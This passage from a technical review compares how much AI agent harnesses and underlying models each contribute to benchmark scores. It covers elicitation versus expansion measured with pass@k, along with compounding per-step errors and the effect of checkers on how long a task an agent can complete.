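How much the harness matters also depends on the type of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agree across harnesses, with 1 meaning full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench but only 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of website navigation, though the uncertainty ranges are wide. Kapoor and colleagues used two web harnesses, one that works from screenshots and one built on browser-automation software. OpenAI's models did better with the screenshots and Claude models with the automation software. The harness determines much of what a model sees of a web page, whereas a code file is the same text in any harness that can open it. The harness matters for a different reason on ARC-AGI-3, where the agent has to learn the rules over many turns and so depends heavily on the harness to preserve what it has worked out.

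### What a richer harness adds to a simple, working loop

A simple loop works if its tool calls run, the model keeps the information it needs from earlier steps, and the budget is large enough to finish. On coding tasks, replacing such a loop with a more elaborate harness usually improves the score only slightly. METR found no clear gain from Claude Code over ReAct, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found almost none over mini-swe-agent for two models. Guo and colleagues collected published results in which Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-swe-agent and 77.6% in OpenHands, a much fuller harness. They conclude that interface design matters more than the number of features.

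Some of these differences may be small because the tests are easy. In Vals AI's September 2026 ranking for SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in mini-swe-agent, so another harness could add at most three points. On tasks where scores had more room to rise, Zhang and colleagues' full harness added up to 9 points over the improved one. They also cite an automated system that repeatedly revised a harness for GPT-5.4 and raised the model's Terminal-Bench 2 score from 69.7% to 77.0%. For coding, a new harness therefore probably adds between zero and about ten points, most often near the low end. There is less evidence for general-assistant tasks, but the 11-point difference between Gemini's two structured harnesses suggests that the choice can matter more there.

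A richer harness can also make an agent worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on series of coding requests, where each request builds on the same changing program. GLM-5.3-Flash broke existing features, as measured by protected tests, in 26% of the series with mini-swe-agent and in 36% to 62% with three richer harnesses. The other three models didn't show this pattern.

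Gains of this size can matter commercially, and a 40-fold difference in tokens certainly does, but they don't depart far enough from the trend to count as capability jumps. The very large increases occurred mostly where the original harness withheld something the model needed or probably didn't work properly. A builder or evaluator who starts with such a harness can still see a sudden improvement. These experiments also compare existing harnesses, mostly general-purpose ones, on tasks that a program can grade, so they can't rule out a future design that gets much more out of the same model.

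## Whether better models need the harness less

Comparisons that hold the model fixed can't show what happens as models improve. If the model's ability limits performance, an elaborate harness should add less to each new model. But a better model may be able to make good use of tools and subagents that a weaker one used poorly, in which case the harness would matter more.

### A new model in an unchanged harness

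In results that Guo and colleagues collected, mini-swe-agent scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. With the newer model, it fixed 120 more of the 500 bugs. Adding a richer harness to a simple, working loop usually improves the score by less than half as much.

The two runs differed in more than the model. The 76.8% run used extended thinking. Opus 4.5 scored 74.4% at a medium reasoning setting, which is still a gain of about 22 points. The harness may have changed as well. The SWE-bench organizers warn that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-swe-agent aren't necessarily comparable, because version 1 extracts commands from the model's text and version 2 uses tool calls. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a full new run because the organizers run this ranking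 themselves, while laboratories usually report their own scores.

The gains continued after Opus 4.5. In Vals AI's ranking for SWE-bench Verified, which also uses mini-swe-agent, Opus 4.5 scored 76.4%, Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% and Opus 5 scored 97.0%. Scores rose most on longer tasks. On bugs that take a person less than 15 minutes, the three models scored 88%, 93% and 98%. On the 42 bugs that take one to four hours, they scored 40%, 74% and 90%. A builder whose users mostly bring long tasks would therefore see a much larger jump than the one in the overall scores.

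Swapping models can also change the price while the score stays about the same. In SWE-bench (2025), GPT-5 did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 in mini-swe-agent but cost quite a bit less. In the Vals AI ranking, DeepSeek V4 Pro came within a point of Opus 5 and cost $0.10 per task, compared with $1.29 for Opus 5. A builder who switched from Opus 5 could make about 12 more attempts at each bug for the same money.

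### When the new model doesn't fit

The new model sometimes does worse. On three benchmarks of terminal and professional work, *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with four harnesses that accept any model, and also tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in their developers' own harnesses. The differences were largest on Terminal-Bench 4. The table gives the number of tasks solved on that benchmark, out of 63.

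| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Developer's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 35 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | – |

Astra solved five fewer tasks than Opus 5 in OpenHands but 19 more in PI, a minimal harness with four tools. Each configuration ran once per task, so the difference of five could be chance, but the difference of 19 almost certainly isn't. The developers' own harnesses weren't reliably the best for their models. Opus 5 got its highest score in Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, and Astra didn't get its highest score in Codex on any of them.

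The run records suggest that much of the fit between model and harness depends on small habits. PI's shell has no default time limit, so a command that hangs can block the rest of the run. Astra sets its own limits on more than half of its shell calls and does well in PI. In one image-editing task, Kimi K3 ran a script that lacked the command to quit the editor. In PI, the run sat idle until the 40-minute deadline. openJiuwen stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout, and Kimi then worked out what was missing and finished the task. OpenHands has the opposite problem, because it ends a run after repeated identical failures. It did this 55 times, and in 48 of those runs Kimi kept sending an edit request without the text to insert.

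Astra is the clearest case of a strong model that needs little from its harness. It got its best scores on two of the three benchmarks in PI, and on Terminal-Bench 4 it cost $4.66 per task in PI, compared with $19.94 for a lower score in DeepSeek Harness. But Opus 5 is also a frontier model, and PI was its worst harness on that benchmark. A model's general capability doesn't predict its habits. The study can't isolate the effect of any one feature, because it didn't match tools or budgets across harnesses and the researchers assembled the openJiuwen agent themselves from a framework's parts.

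Even an upgrade within one model family can improve results a lot or hardly at all. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 67 office tasks involving documents in several languages, scored from 0 to 1 with partial credit.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.797 | 0.923 | +0.126 |
| Codex | 0.612 | 0.698 | +0.086 |
| OpenClaw | 0.709 | 0.778 | +0.069 |
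| Hermes | 0.800 | 0.805 | +0.005 |

Opus 4.8 had both the highest score on the benchmark and the widest spread between harnesses, 0.225. GLM-5.1, a weaker model, had scores within 0.009 of each other across all four harnesses. These figures use the best of three runs. Taking the best result on each task instead reduced the spread for Opus 4.8 to 0.141, so some of the original spread reflects inconsistency from run to run. Claude Code's advantage also depends on the task. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.8 scored slightly lower in Claude Code than in mini-swe-agent (85.8% against 88.6%), though at about a third of the cost.

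Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but his data suggested the opposite. The PolyWorkBench result is another counterexample, but a single model with a wide spread doesn't establish a trend in either direction.

### Bug repair and larger jobs

Hu and colleagues tested whether better models need the harness less by running five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models in both mini-swe-agent and OpenCode, which has many more features. They ranked the models by an outside index of coding ability and ran all ten without reasoning mode.

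In existing results from SWE-bench Verified, the advantage of richer harnesses over mini-swe-agent shrinks as models improve. OpenHands scored 13.6 points higher than mini-swe-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.5 points higher with Claude 4 Sonnet. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a better model leaves fewer bugs for the harness to help with. But OpenHands' gain also fell as a share of the bugs that mini-swe-agent left unfixed, from 29% to 16%. For another harness, that share hardly changed between the same two models, from 22% to 21%, and was 17% with Claude 4 Opus.

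Hu and colleagues' own runs on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repairs, showed a similar but noisier pattern. OpenCode's lead over mini-swe-agent fell from 6 points (18 tasks) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 points (8 tasks) with the strongest, a drop that could easily be chance. With the DeepSeek models, the lead didn't shrink steadily. OpenCode barely helped DeepSeek-R1, helped the middle models more, and made almost no difference to V4-Pro (34.3% against 33.7%). Hu and colleagues suggest that some models are too weak to use a complex harness and others are strong enough to manage without it.

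On bigger and less predictable jobs, OpenCode helped the strong models but mostly not the weak ones. In ProgramBench, the agent gets a working program and has to rebuild it from scratch, which often takes tens of thousands of lines of code. On a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in OpenCode. In GitTaskBench, the agent has to plan how to complete a job using an existing code repository. There, each model family had a similar point at which its models began to do better in OpenCode.

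The two models that gained little from OpenCode on bug repair gained 7 to 9 points from it on the full ProgramBench. Bug repair usually follows a fixed routine and touches few files. Developers have also focused on it for years, which fits the argument that models learn in training what the harness used to supply. The step limit may have added to OpenCode's advantage, because a strong model in OpenCode tends to make several tool calls in one step, and Hu and colleagues cut the limit from ProgramBench's usual 1,000 steps to 300.

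### Components that help and components that hurt

To find out where those points come from, Hu and colleagues added five kinds of component to mini-swe-agent, one of them in two versions, and measured each addition on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. The changes are in percentage points, from starting scores of 42.9 for Qwen3.7-Max and 45.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Added component | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
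|---|---|---|
| Subagents designed for this task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Tools to read, write, edit and find files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| To-do list | Small gain | Small gain |
| Written guides, loaded when needed | Gain | Larger gain |
| General software subagents | Loss | Loss |
| Context compression | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| Everything together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

For builders, the most useful result is that task-specific subagents raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score, while general ones did not. Both kinds increased the number of tool calls by more than 70%, so the extra activity helped only when it addressed what the task required. The general subagents mirror the stages of a software project, such as requirements and architecture. The task-specific ones study how the original program behaves, compare the copy with it, and review the submission.

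For example, when copying the program jq, the agent in plain mini-swe-agent tried the original 133 times but missed much of its core behaviour, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. With the full harness, it tried the original 43 times and its copy passed 68%. On another program, calcurse, the plain agent tried the original only three times before it started writing its copy, which passed 62% of the tests. With the full harness, it tried the original 45 times and its copy passed 75%.

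Context compression cut the tokens sent to the model by 54% and 77%, but Hu and colleagues think it also removed requirements and debugging details that the agent needed later. Runs also became much shorter, falling from 104 steps to 62 with Qwen, so the agents may have stopped before finishing the work. OpenAI's compaction helped on ARC-AGI-3, where the alternative was deleting old messages outright. Here, compression replaced a history that was mostly intact, so the same kind of component can help in one harness and hurt in another.

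The combined harness closed most of the score gap with OpenCode and Claude Code. It included the components that lowered the score on their own, and the experiment didn't test a version without them, so removing them might raise the score further. These results all come from one benchmark.

### Models that fit on a home computer

With a very small model, the harness can determine whether a run produces anything. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran four models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters in five harnesses on a single consumer graphics card. Each of the 18 tasks required the model to produce one or more files, which a program scored from 0 to 1. Wang and Huang wrote the tasks and built one of the harnesses, Mingbird, for small models.

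| Parameters | Mingbird | PI | goose | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 3.7 billion | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.15 |

The smallest model in Mingbird did about as well as a model six times its size in OpenCode. That comparison is fragile, because the smallest model scored only 0.50 and 0.43 in two further collections with Mingbird. Mingbird's lead over goose with a model of that size held up better. It led by 0.51 at first and by 0.48 when Wang and Huang ran both again. The scores measure whether files meet a specification, rather than whether their content is correct. Two human reviewers independently judged the content wrong in eight of 34 outputs that had received full marks.

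Wang and Huang built Mingbird around a final check that keeps a job open until its files exist and pass some tests. Switching this check off made no clear difference at any model size. A rule that blocks repeated tool calls seems to matter much more. Without it, the smallest model's average fell by 0.41, and the model produced no files on eight tasks that it had at least partly completed with the rule on. In one PI run, the same model requested a directory listing 274 times, nearly always in identical words, until the errors filled its context window. ReAct reported such loops in 2022 with a model of 540 billion parameters. The OpenHands runs suggest that current frontier models rarely need this protection, since almost all the repeated failures came from Kimi.

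The table shows two opposite trends as model size increases. Mingbird's lead over its best rival shrinks from 0.48 with the smallest model to 0.08 with the largest, but the gap between the best and worst harness grows from 0.65 to 0.82. That gap grows because mini-swe-agent requires a reply format that the small Qwen models seldom managed, so its scores stayed very low while the others rose. Part of the shrinkage in Mingbird's lead is a ceiling effect, since Mingbird and goose both got full marks on eight tasks with the largest model. The 3.7-billion-parameter model also belongs to a different family from the rest. Wang and Huang conclude that they can't tell from their four sizes whether the harness matters more or less as models grow.

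A model probably needs less help from its harness with tasks it has learned to do itself, such as limiting a slow command or following the usual steps of a bug fix. But its overall need for a harness doesn't fall if people then give it harder work.

### A lead on ARC-AGI-2, held for nine days

On one benchmark, builders twice used composition to overtake every available model, and twice a new model caught up within weeks. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles with coloured grids, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize published these results:

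| System | Date | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | November 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Poetiq's system, using Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 | 54% | $31 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro alone | December 2025 | 54% | $16 |
| Johan Land's system, mainly using GPT-5.2 | 3 February 2026 | 72.9% | $39 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 12 February 2026 | 84.6% | $14 |

Poetiq, a small company, put Gemini 3 Pro in a loop that proposes a solution, checks it and revises it. The loop added 23 points to the model's score at about 38 times the cost. GPT-5.2 Pro then matched the result at half the price. Land's system combined many approaches and beat GPT-5.2 Pro by about 19 points, as large a gain as some new models bring. But without it, a score above 70% would have come only nine days later.

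People who think composition creates capability can point to the size of both gains, which came from outsiders who couldn't change the models' weights. The gains mattered only briefly, though, which fits the view that the model sets the limit. Google describes Deep Think as a mode that explores several hypotheses in parallel, so some of its score may come from composition on Google's own servers, and it isn't clear evidence for either side. Puzzles with checkable examples also suit this kind of search unusually well, so the case is weak evidence of how long a lead would last on work that is harder to check.

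### The winter of 2025–26

The engineers who found coding agents much more useful around Christmas 2025 had received new models and revised harnesses at about the same time. Benchmarks with a fixed harness give some indication of how much the models contributed, but their results differ. In Vals AI's runs of mini-swe-agent on SWE-bench Verified, the improvements were ordinary, with GPT-5.2 scoring 6 points higher than GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 scoring 6.4 points higher than Sonnet 4.5. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, however, Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 35.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 54.0% in a simple harness called Terminus 2. GPT-5.3-Codex, which followed in February, reached 64.7%. The new models alone could have made a large difference to engineers who gave agents long command-line jobs, but may have made little difference to those who mostly asked for small fixes.

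The choice of harness affected scores in the same period. GPT-5 scored 14 points higher in the command-line version of Codex than in Terminus 2, and GPT-5.2 scored 9 points higher, at 62.9%. This is weak evidence of another shrinking gain, because the scores are public leaderboard entries whose versions and budgets may differ, and GPT-5.3-Codex still varied by 14 points between harnesses.

Even perfect measurements might not divide the credit cleanly. Suppose a firm moves from Opus 4.7 in OpenClaw to Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and its results match the PolyWorkBench scores. It goes from 0.709 to 0.923, a gain of 0.214. If one counts the change of model first, the gain divides like this:

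$$\underbrace{(0.778-0.709)}_{\text{model: }0.069}+\underbrace{(0.923-0.778)}_{\text{harness: }0.145}$$

Counting the change of harness first gives a different division:

$$\underbrace{(0.797-0.709)}_{\text{harness: }0.088}+\underbrace{(0.923-0.797)}_{\text{model: }0.126}$$

The model accounts for 32% of the gain in the first calculation and 59% in the second. Both figures are valid. They differ because the new model and the new harness together add 0.057 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and each calculation credits that extra amount to whichever change comes second.

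Engineers in the winter of 2025–26 saw only two of the four combinations: autumn models in autumn harnesses, and winter models in winter harnesses. Someone could still run the other two on the same tasks. Reconstructing how people's use changed would be much harder. An engineer who comes to trust an agent may start giving it whole features instead of single functions, and would then report a larger improvement than any test with fixed tasks could show.

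## Whether a better harness adds abilities or makes old ones reliable

A higher score doesn't show what kind of improvement took place, whichever component caused it. If an agent goes from fixing 30% of a firm's bugs to fixing 60%, it may be failing less often on bugs it could already fix some of the time, which is elicitation. It may also be fixing bugs it never fixed before, however many tries it was allowed, which is expansion.

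The difference matters most to people judging whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a developer tests a model on a harmful task 100 times and it succeeds five times. If a new harness later raises that to 80, the developer underestimated how often the model would succeed but knew it could do the task. If the model had failed all 100 times before the new harness, the developer might have wrongly concluded that it couldn't do the task and chosen safeguards on that basis.

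### Separating the two with repeated attempts

Comparing pass@1 with pass@k can distinguish elicitation from expansion. The table shows three hypothetical harnesses, an old one and two replacements, each given many attempts at the same ten tasks. It adapts an example from *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026).

| Harness | Pass@1 | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
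|---|---|---|---|
| Old: solves six tasks, half the time each | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| A: solves the same six tasks every time | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: solves all ten tasks, 60% of the time each | 60% | 100% | 0% |

A and B have the same pass@1, but A only made old successes reliable, while B added four tasks.

This method comes from a debate about reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models matched or beat them when given many. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a clear example of elicitation. A small mathematics model got 29 problems wrong before training and right afterwards. When the researchers sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29.

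Pass@k can overstate what a system can do because a wrong method sometimes produces a right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that a base model often reached right answers to mathematics problems this way.

A test of k tries can also understate ability, because zero successes don't prove inability. With a success rate of p, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to show that zero successes in 128 tries are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would produce about 230 successes on average. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model may give only safe responses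 in a small test and still reveal dangerous information over billions of requests. The paper's method forecasts such behaviour for up to about a thousand times as many queries as the developer tested.

A score of zero also doesn't mean that further training would fail. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model solved none of a family of puzzles in 128 tries, then solved all of them after training in stages.

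### More reliable on nearly the same tasks

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, applied the comparison to harnesses. (They are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who tested teams of agents.) They used Claude Opus 5 as a coding agent to improve the harnesses over 20 rounds. In each round, it read the code, scores and run records of earlier harnesses, worked out why runs failed, and wrote up to two revised versions. The model that solved the tasks stayed the same. They chose a harness by its score on validation tasks, then compared it with the original on separate test tasks. They also ran a stronger reference in the original harness, either a larger model or the same model with more reasoning effort.

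Three of the five benchmarks are static, meaning the model answers from a prompt and can't look anything up. It diagnoses a disease from described symptoms (Symptom2Disease), names the criminal charges in a case (LawBench), or names the starting chemicals of a reaction (USPTO). The original harness put labelled examples in the prompt. The new one also drew on labelled examples but chose relevant information for each question. The researchers ran these tasks on the open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B.

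| Benchmark | Tries | 20B, old harness | 20B, new harness | 120B, old harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease | 1 | 82.1% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| Symptom2Disease | 64 | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| LawBench | 1 | 18.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| LawBench | 64 | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| USPTO | 1 | 6.3% | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| USPTO | 64 | 28% | 32% | 35% |

On LawBench, the small model in the new harness beat the large one by 16.05 percentage points with one try. The large model overtook it at 11 tries and led by 4 points at 64. To see why, one can split pass@1 into the share of tasks solved at least once and the average success rate on those tasks:

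$$\begin{aligned}
\text{20B, old harness:}\quad & 0.53 \times 0.36 \approx 0.19\\
\text{20B, new harness:}\quad & 0.56 \times 0.79 \approx 0.44\\
\text{120B, old harness:}\quad & 0.60 \times 0.47 \approx 0.28
\end{aligned}$$

The new harness more than doubled the small model's success rate on tasks it solved at least once, but hardly changed the number of such tasks. Of the 25.14 points the small model gained, 21.02 came from 49 tasks that it solved at least once with each harness.

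The remaining tasks suggest that the agent also gained some abilities. With the new harness, it solved seven tasks that it had never solved with the old one, but it never solved four that it had sometimes solved before. The seven new tasks contributed 4.64 points on a 100-task test, so the agent solved them about 66% of the time on average. That is about 42 successes in 64 tries, up from 0, which luck can't plausibly explain. The agent also solved seven new tasks on USPTO, but it averaged fewer than two successes in 64 tries on each, so it might have solved some of them with the old harness in a few more tries.

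The Symptom2Disease result at 64 tries means very little. There are 22 possible diagnoses, so random guessing would find the right one within 64 tries about 95% of the time. Kim and colleagues compare their systems with random guessing only at four and eight tries, where both harnesses do far better than chance.

Some of the new harness's gain may also come from fitting the benchmarks' conventions. The harness chooses between prompt templates based on the number and length of the labels. One template allows several labels in an answer, which suits LawBench because a case can involve several charges. The harness also chose that template for Banking77, a set of bank customers' queries with exactly one correct label each. The model failed one query because it gave a wrong label along with the right one. On Banking77 and two other datasets that the optimization hadn't used, the new harness scored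 6 to 11 points lower than the old one at 64 tries.

### The page the old harness never found

A better harness can produce successes the old one never had, as shown by a question from HotpotQA, where the harness can search Wikipedia passages. The question depends on who produced the film *Blow Out*. The old harness used its second search to restate the question, so in 128 runs it never found the page about the producer, George Litto, and it reported that the passages didn't mention the producer. The new harness searched for the name it had just found. It reached the page in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122.

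More attempts wouldn't have helped the old harness, because restating the question kept leading to the wrong pages. People who think the model sets the limit could point out that Qwen3-8B, the model in this experiment, could probably always have written the better query if the harness had prompted it to. A plain agent that chose its own searches might have found the page too. But anyone who tested the model only in the old harness would have recorded a zero and had no sign that such a simple change would raise the score.

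Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, explain why resampling can't replace a second search. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to find out who the director is and then search for that person. Ten attempts with one search each can't do this unless the model already knows part of the answer. They propose pass@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in k attempts with at most T rounds of interaction in each. Varying k and T separately shows whether an agent failed through bad luck or because it needed more information from its environment.

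Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, make a similar argument about computation. Suppose an answer requires an m-bit value that looks random to the model but that a tool can return. Without the tool, the model has to guess the value, which multiplies its chance of producing the same solution by 2⁻ᵐ. For 40 bits, that is a factor of about one in a trillion. Context length is also a practical limit. A few lines of code can check ten million numbers, but a model that wrote out every check in words would run out of context long before it finished.

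Better prompting mostly can't expand a system in this way, because rewording a question adds no information. The main exception is adding examples or reference material to the prompt, which may be how the new harness solved its seven extra LawBench tasks.

Experiments give some support to these arguments. Lin and Xu compared a tool-using version of Qwen3-8B with the text-only model on 512 hard mathematics problems, with 256 tries at each. Problems that only the tool-using version solved made up 15.4% of the set, and problems that only the text-only model solved made up 1.8%. But the tool-using version had also gone through reinforcement learning, so the tool may not account for the whole difference. Zhai and colleagues trained a model to search without changing its tools. On 100 questions that needed two dependent searches, the trained model solved five that the original had missed in 64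 tries, and missed one that the original had solved. On 100 mathematics problems without tools, which the training didn't cover, it gained three and lost three, so the gain of five on the search questions could easily be chance.

### No advantage on hard tasks

With one try per question, Qwen3-8B in the new harnesses beat Qwen3-32B in the old one across all 300 HotpotQA questions. On the questions labeled hard, the smaller model did not beat the larger one in any selected harness, at any number of tries. At 128 tries, the smaller model solved 70.7% of the hard questions in the old harness and between 70.7% and 73.2% in the new ones, while the larger model solved 78.0%. These percentages fit a set of 41 questions, so the larger model's lead over the smaller model in the new harnesses may be only two or three questions.

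Kim and colleagues then tried to fix this by giving hard questions more weight during optimization. The resulting harness raised the small model's success rate on a single try from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model. With 128 tries, the small model still solved 73.2%, so it solved hard questions more reliably but did not solve more of them. None of the 40 harnesses from one optimization run lifted the small model above the larger one on hard questions.

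The hard tasks in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, leave more room for a harness to add abilities. With medium reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B solved 82.5% of them within 128 tries in the old harness and 88.9% to 92.1% in the new ones. With high reasoning effort, it also reached 92.1% in the old harness. The new harnesses therefore let the model solve more of the hard tasks, but no more than it could solve in the old harness by reasoning longer.

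All the models in this study were small or mid-sized and far weaker than the Claude model that wrote their harnesses. A frontier model may already choose good search queries, or may get more out of a new tool, so the results can't show how much a new harness would expand what the best current models can do.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in more capable models. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1. When the agents could use the benchmark's own tests, five plain attempts solved an average of 82.0% of the tasks, while five attempts with another agent revising the harness along the way solved 79.0%. On 34 tasks held back from the revision process, the original and revised harnesses both averaged 63.2%. The revisions seem to have helped mainly by providing extra attempts.

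Unfamiliar games gave a different result. On the public games of ARC-AGI-3, Wang, Zhu and colleagues started from a strong harness and let the agent rewrite its memory, skills and tools while it played. With the same budget of 2,000 actions, this raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. In one game, Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100, while no other harness they tried with that model got above 12. The agents wrote their own tools, for example to compare successive frames of a game. These gains look more like expansion, which fits the argument about information, since the game keeps giving the agent feedback that it can build into its harness. But the comparison doesn't include many repeated runs of each game, so it can't rule out that the original harness would sometimes have succeeded.

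### When there is only one attempt

For anyone who needs an agent to act unsupervised, a large rise in reliability is arguably a new capability. In the earlier example, harness B can solve every task, but a firm that wants to leave an agent alone overnight would do better with harness A, which always completes the same six. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. Such an agent may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, yet be unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

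They also ran 15 models released over about two years, five times on each task, and measured, among other things, how consistent the results were and whether rewording the instructions changed them. Accuracy rose much faster than their combined measure of reliability, and agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every run. A harness that made agents reliable would therefore provide an improvement that new models have been slow to deliver.

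The objection also has some mathematical support. Wang, Li and colleagues consider a task with five steps, each of which a model gets right 30% of the time. The model completes the task in 0.24% of attempts, and all of 128 attempts would fail about 73% of the time. If training raises each step to 70%, the model completes the task in 17% of attempts. In a test with 128 attempts, this would probably count as expansion, although the model could already do every step. The researchers trained models on single operations in invented algebraic systems and tested them on chains of two to five. Success on the chains closely followed the product of the success rates on the steps, and they regard the result as a genuinely new capability.

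The objection is right about what people can do with an agent. An agent that sends payments can't take back a wrong one and try again, so its success rate on the first attempt is what matters. Better reliability adds much less for someone who can retry cheaply and recognize a success, such as a programmer with a good set of tests. For them, a task that works 5% of the time is already within reach, and better reliability mainly saves money. But the difference between elicitation and expansion still matters for what a developer could have foreseen. Repeated tests in the old harness would have revealed most of the tasks that became reliable on LawBench, though they would have given no hint of the *Blow Out* answer.

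## Why a small improvement can look like a sudden jump

In the earlier five-step example, a large improvement in every step produced what looked like a new ability. On a hundred-step task, one extra percentage point per step can have a larger effect, and a test of single steps might not detect it.

Suppose an agent gets each of n steps right with probability p, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is pⁿ. Setting this to one half and solving for n gives the length of task that the agent completes half the time:

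$$n_{50}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}\approx\frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

| Success per step | Success on a 100-step task | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

The length depends on the error rate, 1 − p. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% hardly shows on a chart, but it halves the error rate and so doubles the length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and argues that tests of short tasks can therefore give a false impression that progress is slowing.

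In the formula, the success rate rises smoothly with p, unlike in the model of agent networks, where roles sustain themselves only above a threshold. The rise looks sudden because most of it falls within a narrow range of p. A 100-step task goes from 10% to 90% success as step accuracy goes from 97.7% to 99.9%.

### A better model and a better checker

Now suppose the harness has a checker that catches and repairs 80% of errors. An error rate of 1% becomes 0.2%, and success on the 100-step task rises from 37% to 82%. If e is the model's error rate and c is the share of errors that the checker repairs, the remaining error rate is e(1 − c). A better model lowers e and a better checker lowers 1 − c, so their effects on achievable task length multiply.

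| | Errors per step | Length completed half the time | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 34 steps | 13% | under 0.1% |
| New model | 1% | 69 steps | 37% | 0.7% |
| Old model with checker | 0.4% | 173 steps | 67% | 13% |
| New model with checker | 0.2% | 346 steps | 82% | 37% |

The new model doubles the length, the checker multiplies it by five, and together they multiply it by ten. Success rates don't multiply this way. On the 100-step task, the checker adds 54 points to the old model and 45 to the new one. On the 500-step task, it adds 13 points to the old model and 36 to the new one. As models improve, the harness therefore seems to matter less on the shorter task and more on the longer one, even though the checker repairs the same share of errors in all four cases. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which a richer harness helped strong models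 little on bug repair and more on rebuilding whole programs. Compounding errors may be part of the reason.

If horizons double every six months, a fivefold increase equals about 14 months of progress, which would count as a jump. Real checkers probably produce a much smaller increase. Most coding agents already run tests, so a second check of the same kind finds fewer new errors. The remaining errors also tend to be hard to see, and a better model presumably makes fewer obvious errors, so c may fall as e does. Wang and Huang, for instance, saw no clear difference when they switched off their harness's final check.

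### Errors that breed errors

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that the agent never recovers from a mistake and that all steps are equally hard. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. In each turn, the model looked up the number for a given word and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce that result, but the model started close to 100%, so its accuracy must have fallen.

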